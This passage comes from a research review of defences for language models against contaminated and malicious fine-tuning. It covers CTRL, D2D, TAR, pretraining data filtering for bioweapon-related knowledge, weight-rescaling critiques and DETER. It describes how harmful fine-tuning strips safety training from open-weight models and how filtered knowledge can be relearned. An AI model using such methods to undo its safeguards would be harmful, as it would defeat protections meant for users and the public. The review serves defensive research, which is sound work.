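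### Choosing examples by type of failure

Coverage can also improve if the developer finds out what kinds of mistake a model keeps making. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, do this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their target is RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model that works as a classifier. One round goes like this:

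1. Give a large language model a premise, the intended label and a few similar examples of every label, and have it write new second sentences.
2. Keep only the sentences that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Ask three other language models to label each one, and keep it only if all three agree with the intended label.
4. Group the remaining failures by similarity. A group might consist of mistakes about negation, numbers or names.
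5. Let a small network choose which groups to train on, within a fixed budget, and retrain the classifier on a mixture of original and chosen examples.
6. Reward the small network according to the result, so that it chooses better in the next round.

The reward is

$$G = \Delta_{\text{robust}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}},$$

where the terms are the gain on a set of difficult validation examples, any loss on ordinary ones, and the share of the budget used. The two β values set the weight of the penalties.

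The table compares the full method with versions that lack one part, and with training on GNLI. GNLI is a set of about 685,000 generated examples that do not target any particular weakness. SNLI contains ordinary examples, Adversarial NLI contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models, and MultiNLI contains text from many genres.

| Training | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
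| Original classifier | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| GNLI | 89.42% | 77.07% | 57.61% |
| Full method | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |
| Random groups of failures | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Groups with the highest loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| No grouping | 90.85% | 78.20% | 69.10% |
| No check by judges | 91.68% | 78.91% | 70.02% |

Filtering left about 6,600 candidates with one way of finding similar examples and 6,000 with another, but they helped more than GNLI's 685,000. On MultiNLI, though, random groups alone gave two thirds of the 17-point gain, and the learned choice of groups added the other 5.8 points. The learned choice also beat choosing the groups with the highest loss, which fits the evidence from images that the hardest examples are not always the most useful.

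Label checking again reduced the amount of data but improved its quality. Checking with one judge left 16,147 examples and gave 91.02% accuracy on SNLI, while checking with three left only 6,438 but raised accuracy to 92.13%. Using three much smaller models as judges gave 90.96%, so the reliability of the judges mattered as well as their number.

The method also worked on FEVER, a benchmark for checking claims against evidence, where a larger version of RoBERTa labelled 82.45% of test claims correctly, compared with 80.24% for the best earlier system in the comparison. But Kazoom and colleagues use "robustness" to mean accuracy on fixed test sets. No attacker searched for inputs that would fool the retrained classifier, so these figures are closer to natural accuracy on hard examples than to robust accuracy.

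### Rewriting clean text to dilute harmful examples

Some developers fine-tune on text from many contributors, a few of whom may be hostile. *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents CTRL, a method that tries to counter harmful examples without finding them. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the model and the training set-up, while the defender knows nothing about the attack and edits only clean text.

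CTRL relies on perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Liu and colleagues noticed that for safety-trained models, safe refusals have the lowest perplexity and harmful answers have higher perplexity. They reasoned that training on low-perplexity text, even about harmless subjects, would reinforce the model's existing tendencies.

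To make such text, they take a question with its answer and ask a language model to revise the answer under 25 different sampling settings. They discard versions that have become much less readable or helpful, keep the three with the lowest perplexity and revise those again, for five rounds.

In the main test, harmful examples made up 5% of a set of 2,000, and the defender added the same number of rewritten ones. The share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered after training fell from 81.5% to 23.5%. This is a drop of 58 percentage points, or the 71% relative reduction reported in the abstract. With 10,000 examples, the share fell from 74.2% to 13.7%. Liu and colleagues call this stage pretraining, but they started from finished models, so the experiment simulates contaminated fine-tuning.

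They also tested an attacker who controls the last round of training. The developer rewrote a quarter of the 2,000 clean examples and trained on them, and the attacker then fine-tuned the model on 50 harmful examples. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered:

| Model | Without CTRL | With CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.2% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 97.9% | 56.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 63.7% |
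| ChatGLM-6B | 100% | 83.5% |

Fifty examples is a very small attack, but it still succeeded against two of the four models on most requests and against a third model on more than half. Larger numbers of harmful examples overwhelmed the defence. *TamperBench* (2026), a later stress test of safety under fine-tuning, lists CTRL as a defence against both contaminated data and malicious fine-tuning. CTRL's own results support its use against contaminated data much more strongly than its use against malicious fine-tuning.

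The comparisons in these tables also lack a control that uses an equal amount of clean text rewritten by a model without regard to perplexity. Liu and colleagues only compared training with and without CTRL, so some of the benefit may come from extra answers in the style of a safety-trained model.

### The opposite recipe also works

D2D, a second method from much the same team, aims for higher perplexity instead of lower. In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model learns something new from surprising text, so the new material should be about safety. They collected more than 500 safety-related phrases from research papers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o work them into answers to ordinary questions. They kept the most surprising versions that remained helpful.

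By default, harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning set and rewritten examples 5%. The developer could train on the rewritten examples before, during or after the contaminated fine-tuning, or at all three stages. The table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that were safe (higher is better) and a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 on ordinary requests.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B, safe replies | Mistral-7B, safe replies | Llama-3-8B, helpfulness |
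|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 11.7% | 3.74 |
| Remove a random half of the data | 8.4% | 5.3% | 3.42 |
| Remove the most surprising half | 51.2% | 37.2% | 3.39 |
| Add ordinary safety examples | 82.7% | 84.5% | 3.62 |
| D2D before | 44.6% | 35.3% | 3.82 |
| D2D during | 83.6% | 72.2% | 3.80 |
| D2D after | 91.7% | 87.5% | 3.86 |
| D2D at all three stages | 99.2% | 96.5% | 3.91 |
| All three stages, without safety phrases | 52.6% | 44.3% | 3.84 |

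The fairest comparison is between D2D during fine-tuning and ordinary safety examples, since both act at the same stage. The two methods made Llama-3-8B about equally safe, but ordinary safety examples did better on Mistral-7B. D2D does not require collecting safety examples, and it kept Llama-3-8B slightly more helpful than they did.

Since CTRL lowers perplexity and D2D raises it, perplexity probably doesn't explain why either works. The last two rows suggest that the content of the text does. Without the safety phrases, the share of safe replies on Llama-3-8B dropped from 99.2% to 52.6%. The CTRL experiments also fit this explanation. When the added examples were about safety, the model answered 20.9% of harmful requests even without rewriting, slightly fewer than the 23.5% it answered with rewritten general text. Rewriting the safety examples lowered the share to 9.6%.

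D2D works best when applied after the attack, because the latest fine-tuning has the most influence on a model. Developers can do this only while they still control the weights. Once someone else has a copy, only the "before" row is relevant, and in that row more than half of Llama-3-8B's replies were unsafe. *Data to Defense* also does not cover hostile prompts.

### Removing knowledge before training

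A method called TAR extends adversarial training to attacks that change a model's weights. As *TamperBench* describes it, TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for several steps on harmful data, then updates the original weights so that the model stays safe after such an attack. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAR takes a lot of compute, and that in earlier tests it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. The paper also reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

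O'Brien and colleagues instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. This means deliberately leaving a gap in the training data, whereas developers usually aim for good coverage. They focused on biology related to biological weapons and used harmless questions from the same field as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter first searches every document for terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. A trained classifier can then check the rest and let harmless ones through. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The full two-stage pipeline used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

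O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. On the standard multiple-choice benchmark, choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

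To test whether the filtered models could withstand changes to their weights, the researchers fine-tuned them on two passes through 24,453 documents about the missing subject, or about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

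O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training documents may be harder to obtain than computing power. The documents they used and the accompanying benchmark cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

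### When the prompt supplies the missing information

Filtering pretraining data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use those facts when it reads them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put them to the models with and without the abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Web search could therefore supply a filtered model with the missing information wherever it is public. O'Brien and colleagues note that a user could then usually search for it without the model.

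Circuit breaking compensated for this weakness, because it impairs the model's use of such text even when the answer is in the prompt. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to some hostile prompts. But no defence tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. Those models weren't consistently harder to make harmful through fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. These tendencies don't require specialised knowledge.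 If so, filtering can't replace training a model to refuse harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed these into the final training phase. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the questions it should have made harder. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess.

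### How durable is the protection?

Researchers have since disputed how much of the resistance to fine-tuning comes from missing knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can have many sets of weights that give identical outputs but learn at different speeds.

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$. One small training step of size η that raises the output changes it by about

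$$\eta\,(u^2+v^2).$$

The output is 1 both when $u = v = 1$ and when $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, but the step adds 2η in the first case and about 100η in the second. The two models contain the same information, yet the second learns about 50 times as fast at first. The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs therefore depends on the form of its weights as well as the information they contain.

Rosati and colleagues applied a cheap rescaling of this general kind to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, then fine-tuned them for 293 updates. The figures are averages over three runs:

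| Model | Accuracy on the attacker's training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled for faster learning | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled for slower learning | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance is an artefact of how the weights are written. Their results on the training questions support this, since the filtered model caught up completely after rescaling. The results on new questions support it less well, because rescaling closed only about three fifths of the gap. The filtered model remained six points behind, though that difference is uncertain with only three runs. Accuracy on training questions can also rise through memorisation. The experiment ran for 293 updates, about 3% of the length of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so it provides little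 evidence about the later stages of such an attack.

Their theoretical point, which is harder to dismiss, is that removing every harmful document guarantees that the weights contain no information about those particular documents, but not that relearning will be slow. Harmless documents may have taught the model most of what relearning requires. Anyone who wants to prove that an attack takes at least a certain amount of effort has to prove something about how the model learns, not only about what it has learned.

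Fine-tuning can undo the protection that filtering provides, at least in other kinds of models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at modelling those proteins but did not affect their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, though an attacker would need more computation to do this with a larger model.

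Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to increase the training an attacker needs to restore unwanted knowledge by suppressing that knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering it. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, they take steps that make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model that had only been filtered. Stronger suppression trades off against performance on the text the developer wants to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models grew. The objection from Rosati and colleagues applies here too, since the number of tokens an attacker needs depends on how the attacker prepares and trains the model.
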